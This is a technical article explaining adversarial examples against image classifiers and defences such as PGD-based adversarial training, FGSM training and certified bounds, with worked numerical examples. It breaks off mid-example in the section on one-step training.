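# Adversarial training and provable defences against adversarial examples

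## What the defence is for and how its goal is written down

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model harder to fool. While the model trains, an attack algorithm searches for small changes to each input that push the model towards a wrong answer, and the model learns from the changed input paired with its original, correct label. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers and have since applied it to language models and game-playing systems. A competing family of methods, called provable or certified defences, starts from the same formula as adversarial training but aims to prove mathematically that no change below a given size can alter the model's answer.

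A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, and returns a score for every possible label. It predicts the label with the highest score. The network's parameters, written θ, determine how it scores an image. Training uses a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when the network scores input x badly given its true label y. The gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes, and ordinary training repeatedly adjusts the parameters against this gradient until the average loss is small. An attacker can instead hold the parameters fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the input, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the loss. The attacker then changes the pixels in the direction that increases it.

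### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) ran such a search in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every network they studied, they could start from a correctly classified image and find a nearly identical one that the network got wrong. They named these inputs adversarial examples. Random noise did far less harm than the changes they had searched for, and an image made to fool one network often fooled another with a different architecture or different training data. In their tutorial slides *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter trace the idea of an opponent who edits inputs back to earlier work by Dalvi and colleagues (2004).

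The best-known adversarial example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They took a photograph of a panda that the image network GoogLeNet labelled correctly and changed every pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. Each value went up or down according to the sign of the input gradient. The network then labelled the picture a gibbon with high confidence.

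Some people have an obvious reason to want such images. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) mention malware that has to pass as a harmless file and advertisements that have to get past an ad blocker. They are less convinced by the often-repeated example of altered road signs, since few attackers would gain from confusing a self-driving car. They also give a reason to study attacks that applies even when there is no attacker. If a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, whereas a deliberate search for the worst case might find it directly.

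### The threat model

The claim "this network resists adversarial examples" is too vague to test. Carlini and colleagues ask for every defence to come with a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In most of the image literature, the attacker's goal is to cause any wrong label, but the owner of a malware detector may care only about malicious files that are classified as benign.

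Researchers usually define the attacker's capabilities by choosing a distance measure and a limit on it. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a survey by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), defines an adversarial example as an input designed to cause a mistake although it resembles a valid input to a human. Human judgements of resemblance are hard to express in a formula, so researchers use a norm instead. The most common is the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any single input value. With a perturbation budget ε, the attacker may add any δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε to the original input x. The attacker can therefore change every pixel value at once, as long as none changes by more than ε. The allowed inputs form a box around x, called the ℓ∞ ball.

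Two budgets became customary, both used in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the budget is 8/255, meaning that each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by up to 8. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, it is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost ten times as much. The larger budget is workable because the pixels in MNIST are nearly all ink or no ink. Goodfellow and colleagues used that fact to justify a budget of 0.25, and added that people read the altered digits without difficulty. The budget has a hard ceiling at 0.5 because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker with more than that can turn any image uniformly grey.

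The choice of 8/255 for photographs rests on inspection, not on an argument of that kind. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) reports that CIFAR-10 images changed by 8/255 look much like the originals, while at 16/255 some look partly modified. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports that changes become visible at 16/255 and that a person can no longer recognise the class at about 30/255. So 8/255 is on the cautious side, and it has remained in use probably because a shared budget makes results comparable. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, follows earlier work in using 8/255, but drops to 3/255 for greyscale images of tissue because larger changes might alter their true label.

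The ℓ∞ ball is a crude substitute for "looks the same". *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) gives a simple counterexample. Hardly anyone would notice a picture being shifted sideways by one pixel, yet for most images this is a large change in every ℓp norm. Carlini and colleagues accept the criticism but still defend using the ball. They argue that a network that cannot withstand small pixel changes will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker, though one that can may well fail too. For images, resistance within the ball therefore seems close to necessary for security but far from sufficient.

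The last part of the threat model is what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's parameters and can compute its gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes adversarial examples on another model and hopes they also fool the target. A network's accuracy can differ greatly between the two. Mądry and colleagues attacked one of their CIFAR-10 networks with seven steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small gradient steps on the input. The network classified 50.0% of the test images correctly when the attack used the network's own gradients, 64.2% when it used a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when that copy had received only ordinary training. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming a white-box attacker, following an old rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works.

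### A linear case

A small example shows why tiny changes add up. A model has three inputs x = (0.4, 0.2, 0.6), weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and an offset b = −0.5, and it predicts "yes" when the score w·x + b is positive. The score is 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.4. If "yes" is correct, 0.4 is the margin, which is how far the score must fall to flip the answer.

An attacker with budget ε lowers the score most by decreasing every input with a positive weight and increasing every input with a negative weight, each by the full ε. The best perturbation is δ = (−ε, +ε, −ε), which lowers the score by 2ε + ε + 0.5ε = 3.5ε. The factor 3.5 is the sum of the absolute weights, written ‖w‖₁. The answer flips once 3.5ε exceeds 0.4, or ε exceeds about 0.114. At ε = 0.12, the inputs become (0.28, 0.32, 0.48) and the score is −0.02.

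At a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, this model is safe, since its score moves by only 0.11. Now take a linear model with 3,072 inputs, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image (32 × 32 × 3), and let every weight have size 0.01, so that no single input matters much. Its ‖w‖₁ is still 30.72, and at the same budget the attacker moves the score by about 0.96. If each input instead moved up or down by 8/255 at random, the score would typically move by only about 0.017, because random changes almost never line up with the weights and most of their effects cancel.

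Goodfellow and colleagues gave a general rule that with n inputs and weights of average size m, the score can move by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single change gets bigger. They tested this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because their designers build them from nearly linear pieces to make them easy to train. As evidence, they showed that a perturbation computed as if the network were linear fools real networks too. This explains a good deal but probably not everything, because Mądry and colleagues later found adversarial perturbations that point against the local gradient, and a linear model has no such perturbations.

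### The objective

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the data. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss at each input with the worst loss anywhere in the allowed set around it:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over inputs and their labels. In the inner maximisation, inside the brackets, the attacker looks for the most damaging δ while the parameters stay fixed. In the outer minimisation, the designer chooses parameters that keep the damage small. Statisticians have studied problems of this form since Abraham Wald's work around 1940.

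The order of the minimisation and maximisation reflects a security assumption. The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* explains that, with the maximum on the inside, the attacker fits the perturbation to the finished parameters, so the designer cannot rely on secrecy or surprise. The defence would succeed if the formula's value were close to zero, because the loss would then be small for practically every allowed perturbation of practically every input, whatever method an attacker used to search for one.

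For the linear model the inner maximum needs no search. Write the label as y = +1 or −1 and use the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−margin)), where the margin is y(w·x + b). The worst allowed perturbation subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from the margin, so the worst-case loss is

$$\log\!\big(1 + e^{\,\epsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w\cdot x + b)}\big).$$

In the three-input example with ε = 0.1, the margin falls from 0.4 to 0.05 and the loss rises from 0.51 to 0.67. Training on this expression resembles the common practice of penalising large weights. However, Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the penalty here is inside the loss, so it can fade once the model classifies an example by a wide margin.

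### Two bounds on one number

For a deep network there is no such expression, and the inner maximum is very hard to compute. Most of these networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. As long as no unit's input crosses zero, the whole network is linear and the worst case is easy to find. But a perturbation can switch units on and off, and the number of on-off patterns can grow exponentially with the number of units.

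*Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early program for proving properties of ReLU networks, showed that checking even simple properties is NP-complete. A method that always gave the right answer in time polynomial in the network's size would also yield polynomial-time methods for many other problems that have none known. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a construction from 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for a set of variables so that every clause in a list holds, where each clause offers three alternatives. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and each clause becomes four ReLU units. The network's largest output over all such inputs is (m − u)/3, where m is the number of clauses and u is the smallest number of clauses that any choice leaves false, so finding that maximum also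 determines whether all the clauses can hold together. The problem remains hard when small random noise is added to all the weights, so the difficulty does not depend on finely tuned values.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that even approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. All of these hardness results concern the worst case, and Soltanalian says explicitly that they do not mean that typical trained networks are hard to check. But training would require solving the problem for every example on every pass through the data, and the tutorial chapter rules out exact methods for that purpose as impractical.

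That leaves bounds. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, sets the two kinds side by side. Any attack returns some particular perturbation, and the loss at that perturbation cannot exceed the maximum, so an attack gives a lower bound. A convex relaxation, which replaces the set of outputs the network can reach with a larger and simpler set, gives an upper bound:

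$$L(\theta,\, x+\delta_{\text{attack}},\, y)\;\le\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\;\le\;\overline{L}_{\text{relaxation}}(\theta, x, y)$$

A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists within the budget, but a failed one may just have been a poor attack. A low enough upper bound proves that no such example exists, but a high one may only mean that the relaxation was loose. Szegedy and colleagues made this last point in 2013 about their own bounds on how fast a network's output can change.

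Adversarial training works only if reducing the lower bound also reduces the true maximum loss. This isn't mathematically guaranteed, and with a weak attack, such as a single gradient step, it sometimes doesn't happen. Certified training instead reduces the upper bound, which the maximum cannot exceed. However, De Palma notes that networks trained only on such bounds do noticeably worse on ordinary, unperturbed inputs.

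### Three accuracies

Researchers use the same bounds to measure defences. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a named set of attacks. This is an upper bound on the true figure, because a better attack might make the network misclassify more inputs. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 56.1% against a single gradient step, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which a verifier has proved that every allowed perturbation leaves the prediction correct. It is a lower bound, since a verifier can fail to find a proof for an input that is safe.

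*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports all three. It measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks, and notes that this measured accuracy cannot be lower than certified accuracy. Suppose a network classifies 85 of 100 test images correctly, 50 of them survive every attack tried, and a verifier proves 30 of those safe. The true robust accuracy is then between 30% and 50%, because the remaining 20 of the 50 images have neither a known counterexample nor a proof of safety.

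## Training against projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues argued in 2017 that PGD comes close enough to the worst case to be used in place of an exact inner maximisation. The networks they trained against it withstood a wider range of attacks than earlier networks had. Their procedure is still the usual starting point for adversarial training on images.

### The procedure

Training runs in batches, as it normally does. For each batch:

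1. For every image x, pick a random starting point in the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the current point. Raise each pixel value by α where the gradient is positive and lower it by α where the gradient is negative.
3. Bring any value that has left the ball back to its nearest edge, and clip all values to the valid pixel range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken k steps, keeping the network's parameters fixed.
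5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, using the perturbed images and their original labels, and update the parameters once.

One round of steps 2 and 3 is, in symbols,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big),$$

where 𝒮 is the set of allowed perturbations and Π is the projection, which returns the nearest allowed point. The attack climbs the loss, so "descent" is an odd name for it. It makes sense only if one thinks of the attack as going down the negative of the loss. Cevher (2023), in *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, a set of lecture slides, objects to the name and adds that practitioners prefer steps along the sign of the gradient to steps along the gradient itself. The sign has a practical advantage, which Mądry and colleagues mention. Every value moves by exactly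 α however large or small the gradient is, so the step size is easy to choose.

On CIFAR-10 they used ε = 8 and α = 2, on the pixel scale from 0 to 255, and k = 7. If a pixel value starts at 100, the attack may move it anywhere between 92 and 108. One possible run, with a random start at 103, goes as follows.

| Step | Sign of the gradient | Value after the step | Value after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
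| 1 | + | 105 | 105 |
| 2 | + | 107 | 107 |
| 3 | + | 109 | 108 |
| 4 | + | 110 | 108 |
| 5 | − | 106 | 106 |
| 6 | + | 108 | 108 |
| 7 | + | 110 | 108 |

The sign can change at step 5 because the effect of this value depends on the other 3,071 values in the image, which have moved by then. A value that starts at 252 could reach 260 within the ball, but clipping stops it at 255.

In *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*, Haldar and Song (2023) study projected gradient descent with infinitely small steps. A value that reaches the edge of the ball stays there while the gradient pushes it outwards, the other values keep moving, and the loss never falls. This result requires a smooth loss. With steps of 2, the attack can overshoot. The path can also end at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at a maximum.

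Each of the attack's seven steps needs a forward pass through the network to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient, and the parameter update needs another pair. Training therefore takes about eight forward-backward passes per image, compared with one in ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps on MNIST, which brings the total to 41 forward-backward passes per image.

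### Steps, step size and restarts

The step size α and the number of steps k have to be chosen together, since a value can move at most αk in one run. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, give the rule α ≥ ε/k, which lets a value that starts at the centre of the ball reach the edge. For seven steps and ε = 8, the smallest such step is about 1.14. A step of 2 allows extra distance, which the attack needs because it starts at a random point and may have to reverse direction. Seven steps of 2 cover 14 of the 16 units between one edge and the other. On MNIST, 40 steps of 0.01 cover 0.4, which is less than the full width of 0.6, but most MNIST pixels are at or near 0 or 1, where clipping leaves them a range of only about 0.3.

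A larger step covers the distance sooner but follows the loss less closely. A single step of size ε uses the gradient at only one point, and Mądry and colleagues found that training on such an attack gave no protection against PGD at the larger budgets. More steps follow the loss better, but each adds a forward-backward pass for every image in every epoch (a full pass through the training data). *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) observes that practitioners generally stop the search well before it converges, and warns that a poor solution to the inner problem can give a misleading parameter update.

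Restarting means running the attack again from a new random point and keeping the worst result. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit from restarts during training, because each image is attacked again in the next epoch from a new starting point. Restarts are useful in testing, where each image would otherwise be attacked only once. The MNIST network classified 93.2% of test images correctly against one run of 40 steps and 90.4% against twenty runs. Increasing a single run from 40 to 100 steps lowered accuracy less, to 91.8%, but took only two and a half times as much computation, compared with twenty times for the twenty runs.

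### Why they trusted the attack

A deep network's loss has many local maxima inside the ball, and a gradient method stops at whichever one it reaches. Earlier researchers had concluded that the inner problem was too hard to solve directly and replaced the loss with a linear approximation. Mądry and colleagues instead examined the maxima. For five test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points per image until the loss stopped rising. They did this for an ordinary network and for an adversarially trained one.

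The final losses for each image fell in a narrow range, but the runs reached different maxima. These maxima were about as far apart as two random points in the ball, and the perturbations were at nearly right angles to each other. On the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Each image therefore had many distinct adversarial perturbations that were about equally damaging. The final losses were much lower on the adversarially trained network than on the ordinary one.

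If the local maxima all have about the same loss, a single run of the attack is a fair substitute for the true worst case. The lower bound it gives would be close to the true maximum, even though nobody can compute that maximum.

The experiment is good evidence that PGD gives consistent results, but weaker evidence that it finds the worst case. The losses are similar but not identical, and a small difference can decide whether the network misclassifies an image. On MNIST, nearly 3% of the test images withstood one run of the attack but were misclassified in another. More seriously, the experiment sampled only maxima that PGD can reach. If a maximum with much higher loss attracted one starting point in a million, 100,000 random starts would miss it about 90% of the time.

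### The first-order adversary

Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima might exist, so they offered their next claim as a conjecture. They conjectured that a first-order adversary, an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input, will not find significantly better local maxima than PGD does. If the conjecture holds, a network that resists PGD resists every first-order attack. They compared this to cryptography, where a system has to withstand only attackers who can compute for a reasonable length of time. Since nearly all of machine learning relies on gradient methods, they considered it natural to assume that attackers are limited to gradients.

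Even if true, the conjecture doesn't cover changes outside the ball or an attacker who finds an isolated maximum by another method, such as an exact solver. It also depends on the attacker's loss, because a gradient-based attack can maximize a different function from the one used in training. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 network using a loss proposed by Carlini and Wagner, thirty steps reduced its accuracy to 46.8%, within one percentage point of the result for twenty steps of ordinary PGD. But Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues later found that adding a term to the loss makes the attack more effective by improving its gradient directions. Their Guided Adversarial Margin Attack is still a first-order attack, so PGD on the standard loss is not the strongest first-order attack.

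### What the first networks achieved

On MNIST at ε = 0.3, an ordinary network classified 99.2% of unperturbed test images correctly, but only 6.4% after a single gradient step perturbed them. The adversarially trained network classified 98.8% of unperturbed images correctly, only 0.4 percentage points fewer, and 89.3% under the strongest attack in the paper, 100 steps of PGD with 20 restarts.

CIFAR-10 was harder. At ε = 8, adversarial training raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 3.5% to 45.8%, but clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. Mądry and colleagues called this "still far from satisfactory", but they also concluded that secure neural networks were within reach. They published their networks and invited others to attack them.

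These 2017 figures are now mostly of historical interest. Later attacks have lowered them somewhat, while larger models and more data have raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 far above 45.8%.

### The effect of network size

The networks had to be large because a robust classifier can need a more complicated boundary than an ordinary one. An ordinary classifier has to separate only the training images, whereas a robust one must separate the whole ball around each image from the balls around images of other classes. A straight line that separates a set of points may still cut through the balls around them.

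Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST by starting with a tiny network, with two filters in its first convolutional layer and four in its second, and repeatedly doubling its size. (A filter is a small pattern of weights that the layer applies at every position in the image.) Ordinary training produced an accurate classifier even at small sizes, but small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label.

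Ignoring the input can be the best solution available to a small network, rather than a failure of the optimiser. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true label. A network that ignores its input and gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1 has a loss of ln 10, about 2.3, and no attack can increase it. A network that responds to its input can have a much higher loss when an attack makes it confidently wrong. A network too small to keep its worst-case loss below 2.3 does better by ignoring the image.

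On CIFAR-10, "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" compared a standard residual network with a version whose layers were ten times as wide, giving it roughly a hundred times as many weights.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary | 92.7% | 0.8% |
| Standard | PGD | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2% | 3.5% |
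| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |

Adversarial training lowered the standard network's clean accuracy by 13.3 points and the wide network's by 7.9. Robust accuracy differed by only 2.1 points between the two. In this comparison, the extra capacity mainly reduced the loss of clean accuracy and did much less for robustness. It would be unwise to extrapolate from only two network sizes, both trained on the same 50,000 images.

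### Why MNIST is a special case

To see how the network reached 89.3% on MNIST, Mądry and colleagues inspected its weights. Only 3 of the 32 filters in the first layer were in use, and each had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter only rescales each pixel. Together with the ReLU unit that follows, it computes ReLU(ax − b) for some constants a and b, which turns any pixel darker than a threshold into zero. A dark pixel therefore still produces zero after an attacker brightens it slightly.

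Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 before it reaches the network can achieve much the same effect as adversarial training. In an average MNIST image, over 80% of the pixels are already exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can change the rounded value only of pixels in that middle range, or about 47 of 784. When they added this rounding step to an ordinarily trained network, its accuracy was at least 88.6% under an iterated white-box attack.

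That figure is somewhat suspect by itself, because rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere and can leave a gradient attack without a useful gradient. But the count of changeable pixels doesn't depend on any attack, and it explains most of the effect. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) supports this explanation with a separate experiment. Adding a thresholding layer to a simple network, with no other change, gave nearly the best robustness then known at ε = 0.1. The paper concludes that thresholding helps mainly on data that is close to binary, which colour photographs are not.

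Mądry and colleagues tried to build the features they saw in their robust network into another network by hand, but PGD fooled the result on every test image. This may be because a ReLU threshold protects only dark pixels. Above the threshold, the output still changes with the input, so an attacker can alter it by darkening bright pixels, whereas rounding protects both dark and bright pixels.

The resulting robustness is also narrow. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated the digits by 20 degrees before running the attack, accuracy dropped to 65% for both the rounding model and Mądry and colleagues' network, although rotation alone caused less than 5% error. When they also flipped five random pixels, both accuracies fell below 50%. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) found that Mądry and colleagues' network did not do much better than simple binarisation,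 and that it was highly vulnerable to attacks limited by the number of changed pixels or by Euclidean distance.

Thresholding can even make a model too robust. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a simple thresholding model that resists changes of up to about 0.5 per pixel. Some changes within that limit make people read a digit as a different one. The image is still identical to the original after thresholding, so the model confidently gives it the old label. I'd treat robust accuracy on MNIST as a check that a method works at all, and use CIFAR-10 to judge how well it works.

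### The parameter update

Step 5 of the procedure computes the gradient as if the perturbed images were ordinary training data. But the most damaging perturbation depends on the parameters and may change when they do. The gradient doesn't account for this, so it isn't obvious that following it reduces the worst-case loss.

Mądry and colleagues justified the step with a theorem that John Danskin published in 1966. For a single image, write g(θ, δ) for the loss under perturbation δ, and φ(θ) for the largest value of g over all allowed δ. Suppose that g has a gradient in θ that varies continuously, and that the allowed set is closed and bounded, as the ℓ∞ ball is. Then the rate at which φ changes as the parameters move in a direction h is

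$$\varphi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta \in \delta^*(\theta)} \; h \cdot \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta, \delta),$$

where δ*(θ) is the set of all perturbations that attain the maximum. If there is only one, the gradient of φ is simply the gradient of the loss at that perturbation, which is what step 5 computes. A small change in the parameters moves the worst perturbation a little, but this has no first-order effect on the loss.

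They used the theorem to derive a corollary that doesn't require a unique maximiser. It states that if δ is any maximiser and the gradient there is not zero, a small enough step against that gradient reduces the worst-case loss.

Madry et al. knew that their networks did not meet the conditions of Danskin's theorem. ReLU units give the loss kinks, where it has no gradient, but they argued that the kinks occupy a negligible share of the parameter space, so training should almost never land on one. The theorem also requires global maxima, whereas PGD finds local ones. They argued that a local maximum is the global one within some smaller region, so the update at least makes progress against attacks confined to that region. In their experiments, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

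### The counterexample

*Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that the corollary is false even when all its conditions hold. Cevher, a co-author, uses a small counterexample in his lecture. The model has one parameter θ, δ ranges from −1 to 1, and the loss is θδ, so the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ gives zero loss, so every δ is a maximiser. For δ = 1, the gradient with respect to θ is 1, so by the corollary, lowering θ should reduce the worst-case loss. But lowering θ from 0 raises |θ|, however small the step.

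The proof by Mądry and colleagues contains a subtle error. They showed that the worst-case loss increases in the direction of the gradient and concluded that it decreases in the opposite direction. This follows if the function is smooth, but at a kink a function can increase in both directions.

Because θ = 0 already minimises |θ|, no step could have helped there. With a second parameter, a step against the gradient at a maximiser can increase the worst-case loss even when another direction would reduce it. Let the loss be 2δu + v, with δ again between −1 and 1, so that the worst case is 2|u| + v. At u = 0, the maximiser δ = 1 has the gradient (2, 1). A step of size η against it changes u to −2η and lowers v by η, so the worst-case loss increases by 4η − η = 3η. The gradients at δ = 1 and δ = −1 are (2, 1) and (−2, 1), and their average is (0, 1). A step against this average lowers v alone,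 which reduces the worst-case loss.

According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), a training update that makes the model less sensitive to one adversarial example can make it more sensitive to another for the same input. Latorre and colleagues propose a remedy called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which computes several adversarial examples for each input and looks for an update that reduces the loss on all of them.

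Exact ties between maximisers are presumably rare in real networks, but near-ties seem to be normal. In another set of slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher shows that attacks from different starting points end far apart with similar losses, as Mądry and colleagues had found with their 100,000 restarts. The many equally damaging maxima that made PGD look trustworthy as an attack also undermine the argument for the parameter update.

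### What it changes in practice

The lack of descent in PGD training has made very little practical difference so far, and Cevher concludes that it "does not seem to matter". On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that DDi was more stable than PGD and gained robustness faster early in training, but only in networks with smooth units and without batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the values inside a network using each batch's statistics. With ReLU units and batch normalisation, PGD training still did better, and they say that current theory cannot explain why.

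The two-parameter example suggests one reason. After the bad step, u is −2η and the only maximiser is δ = −1, where the gradient is (−2, 1). The next update returns u to zero and lowers v by another η. The loss rises by 3η in the first step and falls by 5η in the second, ending 2η below its starting value. Each update overcorrects for one adversarial example, and the next update corrects for the other. Something similar happens in real training, because every epoch attacks each image from a new random start and so probably reaches different maxima over time.

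No theorem guarantees that training against projected gradient descent will reduce a network's worst-case loss, so whoever trains the network needs to measure any reduction, using a stronger attack than the one used in training.

### Later theory

*Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) shows that when the loss is convex in the parameters, as it is for a linear classifier, an update computed at any one loss-maximising perturbation is a subgradient step. A subgradient generalises the gradient to functions with kinks. Subgradient steps may increase the loss, but with suitable step sizes the method still approaches the minimum.

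Deep networks are not convex, so results for them need other assumptions. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) applies a known result for weakly convex losses, meaning those that become convex after one adds a large enough multiple of the squared parameters. To get within a tolerance τ of a point where a smoothed version of the objective is flat, the method needs on the order of 1/τ⁴ steps, so halving the tolerance takes sixteen times as many. In the convex case it needs on the order of 1/τ² steps, but there τ is a tolerance on the loss itself. The result may not apply to actual adversarial training, because every step needs the global solution of the inner problem, which PGD cannot guarantee, and because ReLU networks can have kinks that point upwards like the top of a roof, which weak convexity rules out.

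Other work does not require an exact maximiser. *Towards a constructive framework for control theory* (2025) proves a version of Danskin's theorem that uses approximate maximisers throughout, though it still assumes a continuously differentiable function. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) gives a convergence guarantee for training in which the attack runs until a measure of how much it could still improve is small enough.

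Such guarantees commonly assume that the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation, according to *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (2025). A strongly concave function has a single peak, but the restart experiments found many peaks. The paper uses a weaker assumption but still requires the worst-case loss to be differentiable, which it notes can fail when more than one perturbation maximises the loss. The theory is therefore most complete under conditions that real networks don't seem to meet.

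*Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* reports that gradients are larger and vary more between batches in adversarial training than in ordinary training, which slows the standard optimiser. It proposes an optimiser that limits how much each image contributes to its batch's average gradient.

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, question the objective that Mądry and colleagues used, in which the attacker maximises the same loss that the designer minimises. The attacker wants a wrong answer, which a high cross-entropy loss does not guarantee. Cevher's slides illustrate this with four classes, of which the first is correct. With one perturbation, the network gives them probabilities of 0.49, 0.51, 0 and 0, and with another, 0.26, 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25. An attack that maximises the loss selects the second, because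 its loss is 1.35 against 0.71, even though the network still answers correctly there and would have answered wrongly with the first.

Robey and colleagues therefore let the attacker maximise the amount by which some wrong class outscores the right one, while the designer still minimises cross-entropy. The attack takes more computation because it has to consider each wrong class separately. Cevher presents CIFAR-10 results in which both methods used ten attack steps. Against a strong variant of PGD, the best network from this approach had a robust accuracy of 44.3%, compared with 44.4% for the best one from ordinary PGD training. However, networks trained with the new method lost less of their robustness late in training.

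## Training with a single gradient step, and how it fails

With a one-step attack, training takes two forward-backward passes per image instead of the eight or so needed with seven-step PGD. The usual one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda photograph:

$$x_{\text{FGSM}} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation for a linear model. For a deep network, it relies on a linear approximation of the loss, and training against FGSM can make that approximation inaccurate.

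### One-step training on ImageNet

The saving matters most on large datasets. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used 50 machines to train Google's Inception v3 network on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They perturbed half of the images in each batch. They drew a separate budget for each image, up to 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale, because a network trained at one fixed budget became robust only at that budget.

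Instead of FGSM they used a variant that moves the image towards the class the network considers least likely, written y_LL:

$$x_{\text{LL}} = x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{\text{LL}})).$$

Networks trained on FGSM images classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones, an effect called label leaking. FGSM computes its perturbation from the true label, and a one-step perturbation is so regular that the network can learn to infer the label from it. The effect disappeared with attacks that did not use the true label.

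Adversarial training raised accuracy on one-step adversarial images at ε = 8 from 27.2% to 74.5% and lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.8 points. But when Kurakin and colleagues attacked the trained network with several small steps towards the least likely class, its accuracy fell to 3.0%, hardly better than an ordinary network's 1.8%. They also tried training on multi-step examples, but this didn't help, possibly because their networks were too small.

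### Two ways to reach a low training loss

Tramèr and colleagues explained this failure by looking at what one-step training minimises, which is the loss at a single point near each image. A network can make that loss small by being robust, so that the loss is low throughout the ball. It can also have a high loss somewhere in the ball, as long as the gradient at the image points somewhere else:

$$L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \;\ll\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

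They called this a degenerate minimum. The training objective is about equally low in both cases, so nothing in it favours the robust network.

A one-dimensional example shows how the attack misses. Let the perturbation δ be a single number between −1 and 1, and let the loss be

$$L(\delta) = -0.1\,\delta + 2\max(0,\ \delta - 0.2).$$

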